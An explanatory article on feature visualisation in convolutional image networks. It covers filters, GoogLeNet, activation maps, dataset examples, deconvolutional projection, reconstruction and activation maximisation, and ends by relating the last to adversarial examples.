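# Feature visualisation: finding what a convolutional network has learned, and checking what a driving model uses

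## Convolutional networks and the question feature visualisation answers

Feature visualisation is a set of methods for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher chooses a part of a trained network and either searches a collection of photographs for those that make it respond most strongly, or has a computer generate an image that does. The pictures may show curves, fur or car wheels, and the researcher treats them as evidence about what that part detects. Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks, a type of network designed for images. The chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning says they remain a cornerstone of computer vision alongside a newer design, the vision transformer. Some of them steer cars, and engineers want to know whether such a network uses the lane markings or something irrelevant that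 happened to appear with them in the training videos.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A black-and-white image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer computes new grids of numbers from the ones before it.

The basic operation in a convolutional network uses a filter, a small block of numbers called weights. The network places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, usually with a constant. It then moves the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

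Take a single row of six pixels, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, dark on the left and light on the right, and the filter (−1, 0, 1). The filter fits in four positions:

| Pixels under the filter | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 0) | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | (−1 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) | 0 |

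The filter subtracts the left-hand pixel from the right-hand one. Where the brightness is constant, the two cancel and the output is 0, so the 1s in the output 0, 1, 1, 0 mark the edge. The weights are the same at every position, so an edge further along the row produces the same response further along the output, and the network does not need a separate edge detector for every place in the image.

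The filter's output then goes through a rectifier, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. It leaves 0, 1, 1, 0 unchanged. If the row is reversed to run from light to dark, the filter gives 0, −1, −1, 0, which the ReLU turns into four zeros. Together, the filter and ReLU therefore respond to an edge from dark to light but not to one from light to dark, which would need another filter, such as (1, 0, −1). Without a step like the ReLU between them, several layers of filters would be equivalent to one weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

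Many layers then apply pooling, which shrinks the output by summarising small neighbourhoods. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each. Pooling 0, 1, 1, 0 in pairs gives 1, 1. The result is half as long and still shows that there is an edge, but it locates the edge less precisely, since 1, 0, 0, 1 would also give 1, 1. The distance a filter or pooling window moves at each step is its stride. The filter above had a stride of 1 and the pooling a stride of 2.

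Real filters are two-dimensional and cover all the colours at once. The network studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has 96 filters in its first layer, each 7 pixels by 7 across three colours, which makes 147 weights per filter. Each filter produces its own grid of responses. MIT's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describe k filters as turning one image into k new images, called channels. A single number in a channel is an activation, and the whole grid, shown as a picture, is an activation map. Researchers use "unit" for whichever part of the network they are studying, usually one channel or one output.

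A filter in the second layer works on all the channels of the first, so it can combine, for example, a vertical edge with a horizontal one beside it. It also draws on more of the image. An activation's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. In the example, the receptive field is three pixels after the filter and four after pooling. If the row were longer, a second filter of width three applied to the pooled output would have a receptive field of eight pixels.

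In a classifier the last layer computes one score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax converts the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the logits as the evidence for each class. A class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 0.88, and so do logits of 0 and −2, although in the second case there is less evidence for both classes. Researchers who want to visualise what a network associates with a class therefore tend to use its logit rather than its probability.

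### GoogLeNet and ImageNet

Much of what researchers know about feature visualisation comes from one network, GoogLeNet, which later papers mostly call Inception-V1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Going deeper with convolutions* as an entry for the ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. The competition began in 2010, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its history. The competition's classification task uses about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. GoogLeNet reached a top-5 error of 6.7%, meaning that for 6.7% of the test images the right label was not among its five best guesses.

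The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. Its first layer produces 64 activation maps of 112 by 112. Further strides and pooling reduce the maps to 7 by 7 while the number of channels grows to 1,024. The network then averages each map to a single number and computes the 1,000 logits from those averages. Most of the layers are in nine "Inception modules", each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the resulting channels. Later work often uses the modules' labels, so "mixed4a, unit 11" means one channel in the module that Szegedy and colleagues labelled 4a.

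Gorton (2024), who studied the network again with newer tools, calls it "a well-studied convolutional neural network". It is fairly compact, with a twelfth of the parameters of the 2012 competition winner, but as Christoph Molnar notes in his textbook chapter *Learned Features*, it still has more than 5,000 channels to look at.

### Why someone has to look

We know what the edge filter above is for because a person designed it. Computer vision researchers used to design whole banks of such filters by hand, according to the MIT notes. In a convolutional network, the weights start with no useful pattern and are set by training. The network processes a labelled photograph, a loss function measures how far its probabilities are from the correct label, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. The training program then adjusts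 every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Zeiler and Fergus did this for 70 passes through 1.3 million images, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

The training labels name classes such as dog breeds. Nobody labels edges for the network or assigns channel 11 to fur. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues studied a group of channels in Inception-V1 that respond to curves at particular orientations. They remarked that these channels "fell out of gradient descent", the procedure that adjusts the weights, although the network's task was several levels of abstraction away from curves.

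Training produces a long list of numbers, the network's weights. Researchers can display the first layer's weights as small pictures because each weight lines up with a pixel. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, noted that such displays were already common and often showed edges or pen strokes. This does not work for deeper filters, because their weights apply to the channels of the previous layer and a picture of them means little.

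Researchers study a convolutional network's responses to images, much as neuroscientists study the brain's. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares this to the experiments of Hubel and Wiesel in the 1950s. They showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Artificial networks are much easier to study this way, because the experimenter can read every activation and repeat every experiment.

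### What a unit detects, and what mattered in one image

Feature visualisation is easy to confuse with attribution. Feature visualisation methods find what a unit responds to across all possible images. Attribution methods find which parts of one particular image influenced the network's response to it, and they usually produce a saliency map, a picture in which the influential pixels are highlighted.

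For the edge filter alone, the two answers are the same. Among patterns of a given size, the one that excites it most is proportional to the filter itself, (−1, 0, 1), and the influences of the three pixels on the response are also −1, 0 and 1. With a ReLU added, the answers can differ. At the edge in the light-to-dark row, the output is zero and stays zero when any pixel changes slightly, so by this measure no pixel there has any influence, even though the unit still detects dark-to-light edges. A deep network has millions of these on-off conditions, and a pixel's influence depends on the rest of the image.

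Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did both in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. To show what their network associated with a class, they started from a blank image and generated one with a high logit for that class. They describe the result as "not specific to any particular image". For their saliency maps, they started from a real photograph and computed the derivative of the class's logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the logit changes as the pixel changes. The map shows the largest absolute derivative across each pixel's three colour channels.

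Zeiler and Fergus used a cruder form of attribution, sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the channel that responded most strongly in the fifth layer picked out the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. An accurate picture of what that channel detects would therefore have been a poor guide to why the network gave its answer. Conversely, a saliency map can highlight the wheel without showing whether roundness, rubber or the tarmac underneath affected the output.

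Earlier work did not always separate feature visualisation from attribution. Under the heading "Feature Visualization", Zeiler and Fergus took the nine images that most strongly activated a channel and projected each activation back onto the pixels that produced it. This combines a search for strong examples with attribution on each. For one channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common until the projections highlighted the grass in the background. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, classed grey-square tests, derivative maps and generated images all as feature visualisation. A year later, Olah and colleagues separated the two terms in the way that is now standard, and noted that attribution had also been called "feature visualization".

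Papers on driving still use the term in its older sense. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) has a section called "Feature Visualization" that consists of saliency maps, one of them with highlights around road markers, other vehicles and their shadows. Engineers who ask what a driving model uses mostly want to know which parts of the camera image affected the steering at a given moment, which is a question of attribution. Feature visualisation would help answer other questions, such as whether the network contains a unit that responds to lane markings on any road.

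### Origins

Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea of generating an image for a unit in 2009, calling it activation maximisation. They tried it on an older kind of network, trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of photographs, and were surprised that nine different random starting images mostly led to the same pattern. In 2013, the same year as Zeiler and Fergus's projections, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) offered a tool for watching activations change live in front of a webcam and new ways of making generated images recognisable. Google's DeepDream pictures, which exaggerate whatever activates an entire layer, also date from 2015. The article by Olah and colleagues, published in the online journal Distill in November 2017, drew the techniques together,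 and its appendix has a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet.

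## Following an image through the layers

The most direct way to study a trained network is to give it a real photograph and look at the resulting activations. Researchers developed most of the techniques for this between 2013 and 2015, using AlexNet and closely related networks. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives all the activations of the previous layer.

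### Activation maps

Activation maps are usually shown in greyscale, with brighter pixels for higher activations. A bright spot at the upper left means the filter responded to something at the upper left of the photograph. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 activations, so its response to a photograph fits on a screen as a grid of small squares. The units in the fully connected layers come in an arbitrary order, so their positions in a plot have no meaning.

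Early maps look like the photograph because each activation depends on only a small patch of it. In the copy of AlexNet studied in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), the receptive field of a first-layer activation is 11 pixels wide, in an image 227 pixels wide. A filter for vertical edges therefore produces something like a pencil drawing of the scene's vertical edges in their original positions. By the fifth layer, the receptive field is 163 pixels wide, and only 13 activations span the width of the image. A map from that layer is often one or two blobs on a black background.

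Software has to enlarge the blob to place it on the photograph, so it is easy to read too much into it. The procedure in Molnar's *Learned Features* stretches the map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above a threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed. The result looks like an outline of an object, but most of its precision comes from the stretching. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) calls this kind of enlargement a rather strong assumption, and adds that marking the whole receptive field instead is not very informative, since it tends to be broad in deep networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that, for some layers, the area that affects an activation can be a good deal smaller than the receptive field.

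The map also does not show what the channel responded to. A blob over a face could be a response to skin, an eye or a round outline. To find out, you can change the image and see whether the blob remains. The display tool that Yosinski and colleagues released with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* makes this quick, because a user can tilt an object in front of the webcam, cover half of it or swap it for another while watching the maps.

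With this tool, Yosinski and colleagues found a fifth-layer channel, number 151, that responded to faces under changes of size, pose and lighting, including a cat's face and lions. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network learned this detector without face labels. Their explanation is that faces are useful partial information for deciding on other classes. They were also surprised to find single channels for text, flowers and fruit, since they might have expected each of these to be spread over many channels. When the camera showed a scene containing none of the 1,000 classes, camera noise alone made the class probabilities jump about, while the fifth-layer detectors for faces and shoulders were much steadier. A single still photograph would not have shown this difference. The findings do depend on what the user thinks to show the camera.

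Researchers still use activation maps. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) includes maps from four channels of a recent vision model, and the original picture is visible in each.

### Dataset examples

Dataset examples are the images that make one channel respond most strongly, whereas an activation map covers every channel's response to a single image. To find them, a program runs a whole collection of images through the network, records how strongly the channel responded to each, and shows the top few, traditionally nine. It often crops each one to the patch that produced the response. A person then looks for what the images have in common.

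All the images are real, so they have none of the strange artefacts that generated images can contain. The program can also show weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues describe a channel of GoogLeNet whose generated image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. But the dataset examples included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, which made fur texture the better description.

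The method has two well-known weaknesses. One is that it cannot separate things that occur together. In Molnar's example, if the top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, the channel may respond to the dog, the ball or only the combination. Looking further down the ranking helps only if the collection also has images of each without the other.

The other weakness is that the collection may not contain the images that matter. There are vastly more possible images than any collection holds, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that many of the informative ones may be missing. Even when the collection has them, they may not reach the top nine. The top nine images for channel 151 were all human faces, with no cats or lions. The top nine for another fifth-layer channel were all dogs, but on the live display the channel also responded to flowers printed on a blanket.

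The same method works on language models, with sentences in place of photographs, and results there are evidence that the choice of collection matters. Bolukbasi and colleagues took directions (weighted combinations of units) in the language model BERT and collected top examples for them from several bodies of text. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which text the examples came from. A description based on dataset examples therefore describes the unit's behaviour on that dataset.

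*Open Problems* nevertheless calls this the simplest method available and a widely used one, and recent papers still use it. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to all 352,256 units of one type in LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, taking the 50 strongest examples for each unit from 23,000 image-text pairs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that vision papers commonly show only the single strongest image, and reports that units become significantly easier to interpret when the most activated patch and class appear beside it. The patch helps show whether a unit is responding to the dog or the ball.

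People cannot inspect hundreds of thousands of units by themselves, so other models now do part of the work. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes two such systems: MILAN, a small network that writes a description of a unit's top images, and MAIA, an agent built on a language model. MAIA can also edit an image or generate a new one, so it could remove the tennis ball and check whether the response drops. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the language model that writes the explanation receives only captions of image patches, each with an activation score from 0 to 10. For one unit, a patch of grass scored 5 and a patch of cloudy sky scored 6. If the unit responds to something the two patches share that is missing from both captions, the explanation will leave it out.

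### Deconvolutional projection

Zeiler and Fergus projected a single activation back onto the pixels to see which part of a photograph had caused it. They called the method a deconvnet because it uses the parts of a convolutional network in reverse.

They first run the photograph forwards. At every max-pooling step they store the position of the largest number in each neighbourhood, and they call these stored positions switches. Then they set all the other activations in the chosen layer to zero and work back to the pixels, repeating three operations for each layer:

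1. Unpooling puts each number back in the position that the switch recorded, with zeros around it.
2. A ReLU removes any negative numbers.
3. The layer's own filters, flipped, spread each number over the patch it came from, in proportion to the weights.

For example, the edge filter (−1, 0, 1) applied to the pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gave 0, 1, 1, 0, and pooling in pairs reduced this to 1, 1. To project the first of those two numbers, we set the second to zero. The switch records that the first came from the second position in its pair, so unpooling gives 0, 1, 0, 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. At that position the filter covered the second, third and fourth pixels, so the projection is 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, dark on the left and light on the right, centred next to the edge. Without the switch, we couldn't tell which position the number came from, and choosing the first would put the projected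 pattern one pixel too far to the left.

Zeiler and Fergus made projections for a random selection of channels in each layer above the first. Second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer channels responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Fourth-layer channels were more closely tied to particular classes, responding to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Fifth-layer channels responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses. Zeiler and Fergus also repeated the projections during training and found that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

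The projections also revealed a fault in AlexNet that the error rate alone would not have located. Its first-layer filters were 11 pixels wide and moved 4 pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus saw that these filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that the second-layer pictures contained aliasing, the false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely. They reduced the filters to 7 pixels and moved them 2 pixels at a time. The artefacts disappeared, and the top-5 error of a single network on the validation images fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. Their network also had denser connections in the third to fifth layers, so the new filters may not account for the whole improvement.

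Tests of whether the projections can be trusted have given mixed results. Zeiler and Fergus checked some with their grey-square test. When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, the channel's activity dropped sharply, as it should if the projection is accurate. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave a photograph of a tabby cat to VGG-16, a deeper ImageNet classifier, and projected the logits of several different classes. The pictures were almost the same for every class. They then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly to make the network answer "busby", a kind of fur hat. This greatly changed a saliency map made from derivatives but hardly changed the projection.

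Nie and colleagues' most telling test used a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. As long as it contained max-pooling, the projection was still a recognisable cat. They attribute this to the switches. Max-pooling mostly selects positions where a filter matches the patch beneath it, and adding up many filters that each resemble a patch roughly rebuilds the patch. On this explanation, the method is partly copying the photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) had already found that in a network without max-pooling, and so without switches, projections from the higher layers were not sharp or recognisable.

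This criticism is strongest for class scores. Nie and colleagues found that the pictures look alike because of the first fully connected layer, whose units all project back to nearly the same image. Zeiler and Fergus projected channels from convolutional layers instead, and their projections clearly differ from channel to channel. Still, the cat from the random network shows that a crisp, recognisable projection is no evidence that a network has learned anything.

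*Striving for Simplicity* proposed a replacement, guided backpropagation, which also blocks the backward signal at units the photograph left inactive. It gives cleaner pictures, but Nie and colleagues showed that it too recovers the image, even without pooling. Both methods are now used mainly for attribution, and the 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* classifies them as attribution methods.

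### Reconstruction from a layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi asked how much of a photograph one can recover from a layer's activations alone, without switches or any other help from the layers in between. Write $\Phi(x)$ for all the activations that an image $x$ produces in the chosen layer, and $x_0$ for the original photograph. Leaving out a further penalty on extreme pixel values, they look for the image that minimises

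$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(x_0)\rVert^2}+\lambda R(x), \qquad R(x)=\sum_{i,j}\left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right]$$

The first term is the distance between the two sets of activations. The second, a version of a penalty called total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels over several hundred steps, while the network's weights stay fixed.

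The penalty is necessary because many images produce the same activations. With the edge filter and pooling from the earlier example, the rows 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 both give 1, 1. Their penalties are 1 and 3, so the search selects the clean edge over the jagged one. But the row 0, 0, 1/3, 1, 4/3, 4/3 also gives 1, 1, and its penalty is only 2/3. The "best" reconstruction is therefore an edge with the wrong brightness, blurred by the penalty.

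In their copy of AlexNet, Mahendran and Vedaldi could recover the photograph almost perfectly from the first few layers. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers were still faithful, though increasingly fuzzy with depth, but those from the fully connected layers had similar parts in different arrangements. When they reconstructed a photograph of a flamingo from the last two layers, the result showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, at various positions and sizes. Even reconstructions from the 1,000 logits contained some recognisable elements of the scene. The network had evidently discarded position and number but kept a rough sketch of the object, which is enough to name it.

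The fuzziness is harder to interpret because the pictures depend on both the layer and the penalty. The penalty for each layer was chosen partly by eye, and it is a hundred times stronger for the deepest layers than for the first ones. With a much weaker penalty, the reconstructions from deep layers matched the activations even more closely but barely resembled natural images. The pictures still show that very different images can produce nearly the same activations in the network.

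Other researchers soon replaced the slow search with a second network, trained on many photographs to turn activations back into pixels in one pass. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) used such a decoder to recover colours and rough contours from the higher layers and even from the class probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi's procedure is now little more than a starting point, but reconstruction is still an active subject. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained decoders for two vision models with the same design, SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP learned only to match pictures with text, while SigLIP2 also had to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images. The reconstructions from SigLIP2 were consistently better, so the extra tasks seem to make a model retain more of the picture. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*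 (Shu, 2026) works back from a selected feature by estimating the earlier activations that led to it, instead of searching for a matching image.

A decoder trained on photographs can mislead in its own way, by filling in plausible detail that the layer did not preserve. Neukirch and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic images, and guide it with the final activation maps of a classifier. For ResNet50, a convolutional network, the top guess for the original photograph was among the top five for the reconstruction 87% of the time. When they first averaged each map to a single number, the figure fell to 47%, so the positions of the activations still carry a good deal of information at the end of the network. But the activations of the full reconstructions had a typical cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match.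 The reconstructions look realistic because of the generator, and some of their detail did not come from the layer.

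## Generating an image that activates a unit

Dataset examples are limited to existing photographs. Activation maximisation avoids this limit by generating the image. A program starts from noise or plain grey, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the chosen unit's activation, and adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation. It repeats these steps, often hundreds or thousands of times.

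### The procedure

Write $x$ for the image and $a(x)$ for the activation it produces in the unit. The goal is the image with the highest activation of all,

$$x^*=\arg\max_x a(x)$$

and each step towards it is

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

The last term is the gradient, which contains the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel, and $\eta$ sets the step size. This method of increasing the activation is called gradient ascent.

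Training uses backpropagation to adjust the network's weights while the photographs stay fixed. Activation maximisation uses the same method but freezes the weights, continues backpropagation down to the pixels, and adjusts those instead. Because the network never changes, the program can work through thousands of its units one after another.

For the edge filter (−1, 0, 1) and an image of three pixels, the activation is the right-hand pixel minus the left-hand one. The gradient is therefore (−1, 0, 1) whatever the image looks like. Starting from uniform grey with a step size of 0.1, the program produces:

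| Steps taken | Pixels | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 |

After five steps the image shows an edge from black to white, although the procedure was never given an example of one. The middle pixel is still the grey of the starting image because its weight is zero, so its value is not evidence about the filter.

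The formula has no stopping point, so a sixth step would give −0.1, 0.5, 1.1, which is no longer a valid image, and further steps would raise the activation without limit. Erhan and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the image after every step so that its overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) matched the average for their training images. Simonyan and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared pixel values, from the quantity they were maximising. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. In the example, with $\lambda = 1$ and an average image of plain grey, the search ends at −0.5, 0, 0.5, and adding the grey gives 0, 0.5, 1 again.

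Deeper units are harder to maximise because their activation can have several peaks. Suppose a second-layer unit adds the output of a dark-to-light edge detector to twice the output of a light-to-dark one, each after a ReLU. If the program starts from the pixels 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, each step sharpens the dark-to-light edge. With pixels kept between 0 and 1, it ends at 0, 0.5, 1, where the activation is 1. The opposite edge, 1, 0.5, 0, would give 2, but the program could reach it only by first lowering the activation. The program therefore stops at a local maximum, where no small change to the image increases the activation, and it cannot detect that a better image exists.

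The obvious check is to run the search from several starting points. When Erhan and colleagues did this, nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern and reached very similar activations. They reasoned that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units had a single main peak. Their inputs were small, at most 28 by 28 pixels, and results can be less stable in a much larger model. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that removes noise in many stages. For one channel, the method produced butterfly shapes at one stage, but at two others it produced noise that changed with the random seed.

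### Choosing what to maximise

The program can maximise any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the pixels. *Feature Visualization* lists five common choices:

| Target | Quantity maximised |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One activation, from one channel at one position |
| Channel | The channel's activations at every position, taken together |
| Layer | The squares of all the layer's activations, added up |
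| Class logit | The score for one class before the softmax |
| Class probability | The probability of that class after the softmax |

When the target is a single neuron, only the pixels in its receptive field affect its activation, so the rest of the image stays as it started. Optimising for a channel includes its activation at every position, so the same pattern can appear all over the image. Olah and colleagues made most of their images this way because they wanted to know what the filter detects, not where.

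Later researchers have also maximised targets other than units. *SALVE* (2025) maximises a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a layer's activations using a few items from a large learned list. The procedure is the same because backpropagation passes through the autoencoder as it would through any other layer.

Maximising a whole layer produces DeepDream pictures. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) usually started from a photograph instead of noise and strengthened whatever the layer had already detected in it. Squaring the activations has this effect because the gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so an activation of 3 has three times the pull on the pixels of an activation of 1 with an equally steep gradient. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird activates bird-related channels slightly. The first steps make it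 more bird-like, those channels respond more strongly, and after many rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky.

Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole objects. One network trained mostly on images of animals filled clouds with animals, including a cross between a pig and a snail. The starting photograph also affected the result. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. A DeepDream picture gives a rough idea of how complex a layer's patterns are, but is poor evidence about any particular unit, because hundreds of channels and the photograph all contribute to it.

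For a class, the choice is between the logit and the probability. The probability may look like the natural target, since it is what the classifier reports. But using $S_k$ and $P_k$ for the logit and probability of class $k$, as before, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x}=P_c\left[(1-P_c)\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_{k\ne c}P_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets raises the logit of the chosen class and the second lowers the logits of its rivals. The rivals' probabilities add up to $1-P_c$, so the two terms carry equal total weight. Suppose that Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are the only plausible classes. Fur that raises both logits equally doesn't change the husky's probability, but lowering the Eskimo dog logit increases it as much as raising the husky logit by the same amount. The program can therefore produce an image that gets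 a high husky probability but shows very little of a husky. Simonyan and colleagues tried both targets and chose the logit, because maximising the probability gave images that were "not visually prominent".

Olah and colleagues also preferred the logit but were not sure that this standard explanation was right. They suggested that the softmax might be hard to optimise through. One possible reason is that everything in the formula is multiplied by $P_c$, which starts at around 0.001 for a network with 1,000 classes, so the first steps are tiny. Using the logarithm of the probability removes that factor. But when they tried a standard trick of this kind, the results seemed no better than with the raw probability, which is some evidence that the tiny first steps are not the problem.

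Maximising the probability can also be useful. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image generated for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike. Maximising the probability of "hartebeest" also suppresses "impala", which helps if you want to know what distinguishes the two. Nguyen and colleagues, like Olah and colleagues, regard the probability as a principled target once something else keeps the image realistic.

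### The case for generating over searching

Generating an image is slower than searching a collection and harder to get right. Its main advantage, which Olah and colleagues put forward, is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. In Molnar's example of the dog with a tennis ball, if the ball has no effect on the activation, its pixels have a gradient of zero, so nothing steers the program towards drawing one.

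The edge filter shows the same thing on a small scale. Suppose the middle pixel matches the right-hand one in every image in a collection. The top dataset example would be 0, 1, 1, from which a reader could wrongly conclude that the unit needs a light area two pixels wide. The generated image, 0, 0.5, 1, has the same activation but leaves the middle pixel grey. Readers can interpret this correctly only if they know that grey was the starting value, and in a real picture it is much harder to tell which parts the unit caused. Researchers tested only later whether people can work out causes from such pictures.

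In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for the class "dumbbell" and found that the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. An arm is not part of a dumbbell, but it had become one of the causes of a high score in this network. Photographs of weightlifters would not have revealed this, because they would have included arms either way. The generated image doesn't show how much the arms matter, and in particular whether the network would still recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor, which could be tested by showing it a photograph of one.

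Generation also works without access to the training images, which a company may not release. Researchers can use it to find out how an image would have to change for a second unit to respond too, which they couldn't learn from any fixed collection of images.

However, generating an image instead of choosing one from the collection can push a unit's activation far above its normal range. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts activity in the human brain. An image optimised for a region that responds to faces produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of a face. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found something similar in Stable Diffusion, where one channel that normally reaches activations of 3 to 5 reached 14.3 on its generated image, a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and fur. The unit does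 respond to such images, but they may not be a good guide to what it does in ordinary use.

### Why the plain method produces noise

Activation maximisation, applied to a deep network exactly as described, usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless speckle. Nguyen and colleagues show one that a version of AlexNet classifies as "bell pepper", although nobody would recognise a pepper in it. Olah and colleagues report that if the program runs for long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear, but the speckle still dominates.

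Part of the explanation is arithmetic. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. Take a linear unit, one that simply multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.01. Now change every number by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds only about 0.0001 to the activation, but every one of them pushes in the same direction, so together they add

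$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 15$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image, which is practically invisible. If the program chose the direction of each change at random, the effects would almost cancel out. With weights all of size 0.01, the unit's activation would typically change by only about 0.04. When the changes follow the gradient, their effects add up, so the program can get a large activation from thousands of these tiny adjustments without drawing a pepper.

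This calculation comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images slightly altered to make a network misclassify them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear units. They used this idea to propose a quick attack that computes the gradient of the loss once, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. On GoogLeNet, a change of 0.007 per pixel, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, was enough to change the label of a photograph. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, a change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and the added pattern looked unrelated to 3s or 7s.

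Activation maximisation and adversarial attacks are nearly the same procedure with different starting points. Gradient ascent from random noise gives a speckled image that strongly activates the unit. Starting from a photograph, it can give an almost identical photograph that the network labels differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite an example in which a school bus is labelled "ostrich". Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used one framework for both procedures in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. To make a convolutional network label a ladybird as a monarch butterfly, they maximised the butterfly logit for 30 steps and limited the change in each pixel to 0.01. For a vision transformer, they had to raise the limit to 0.05.

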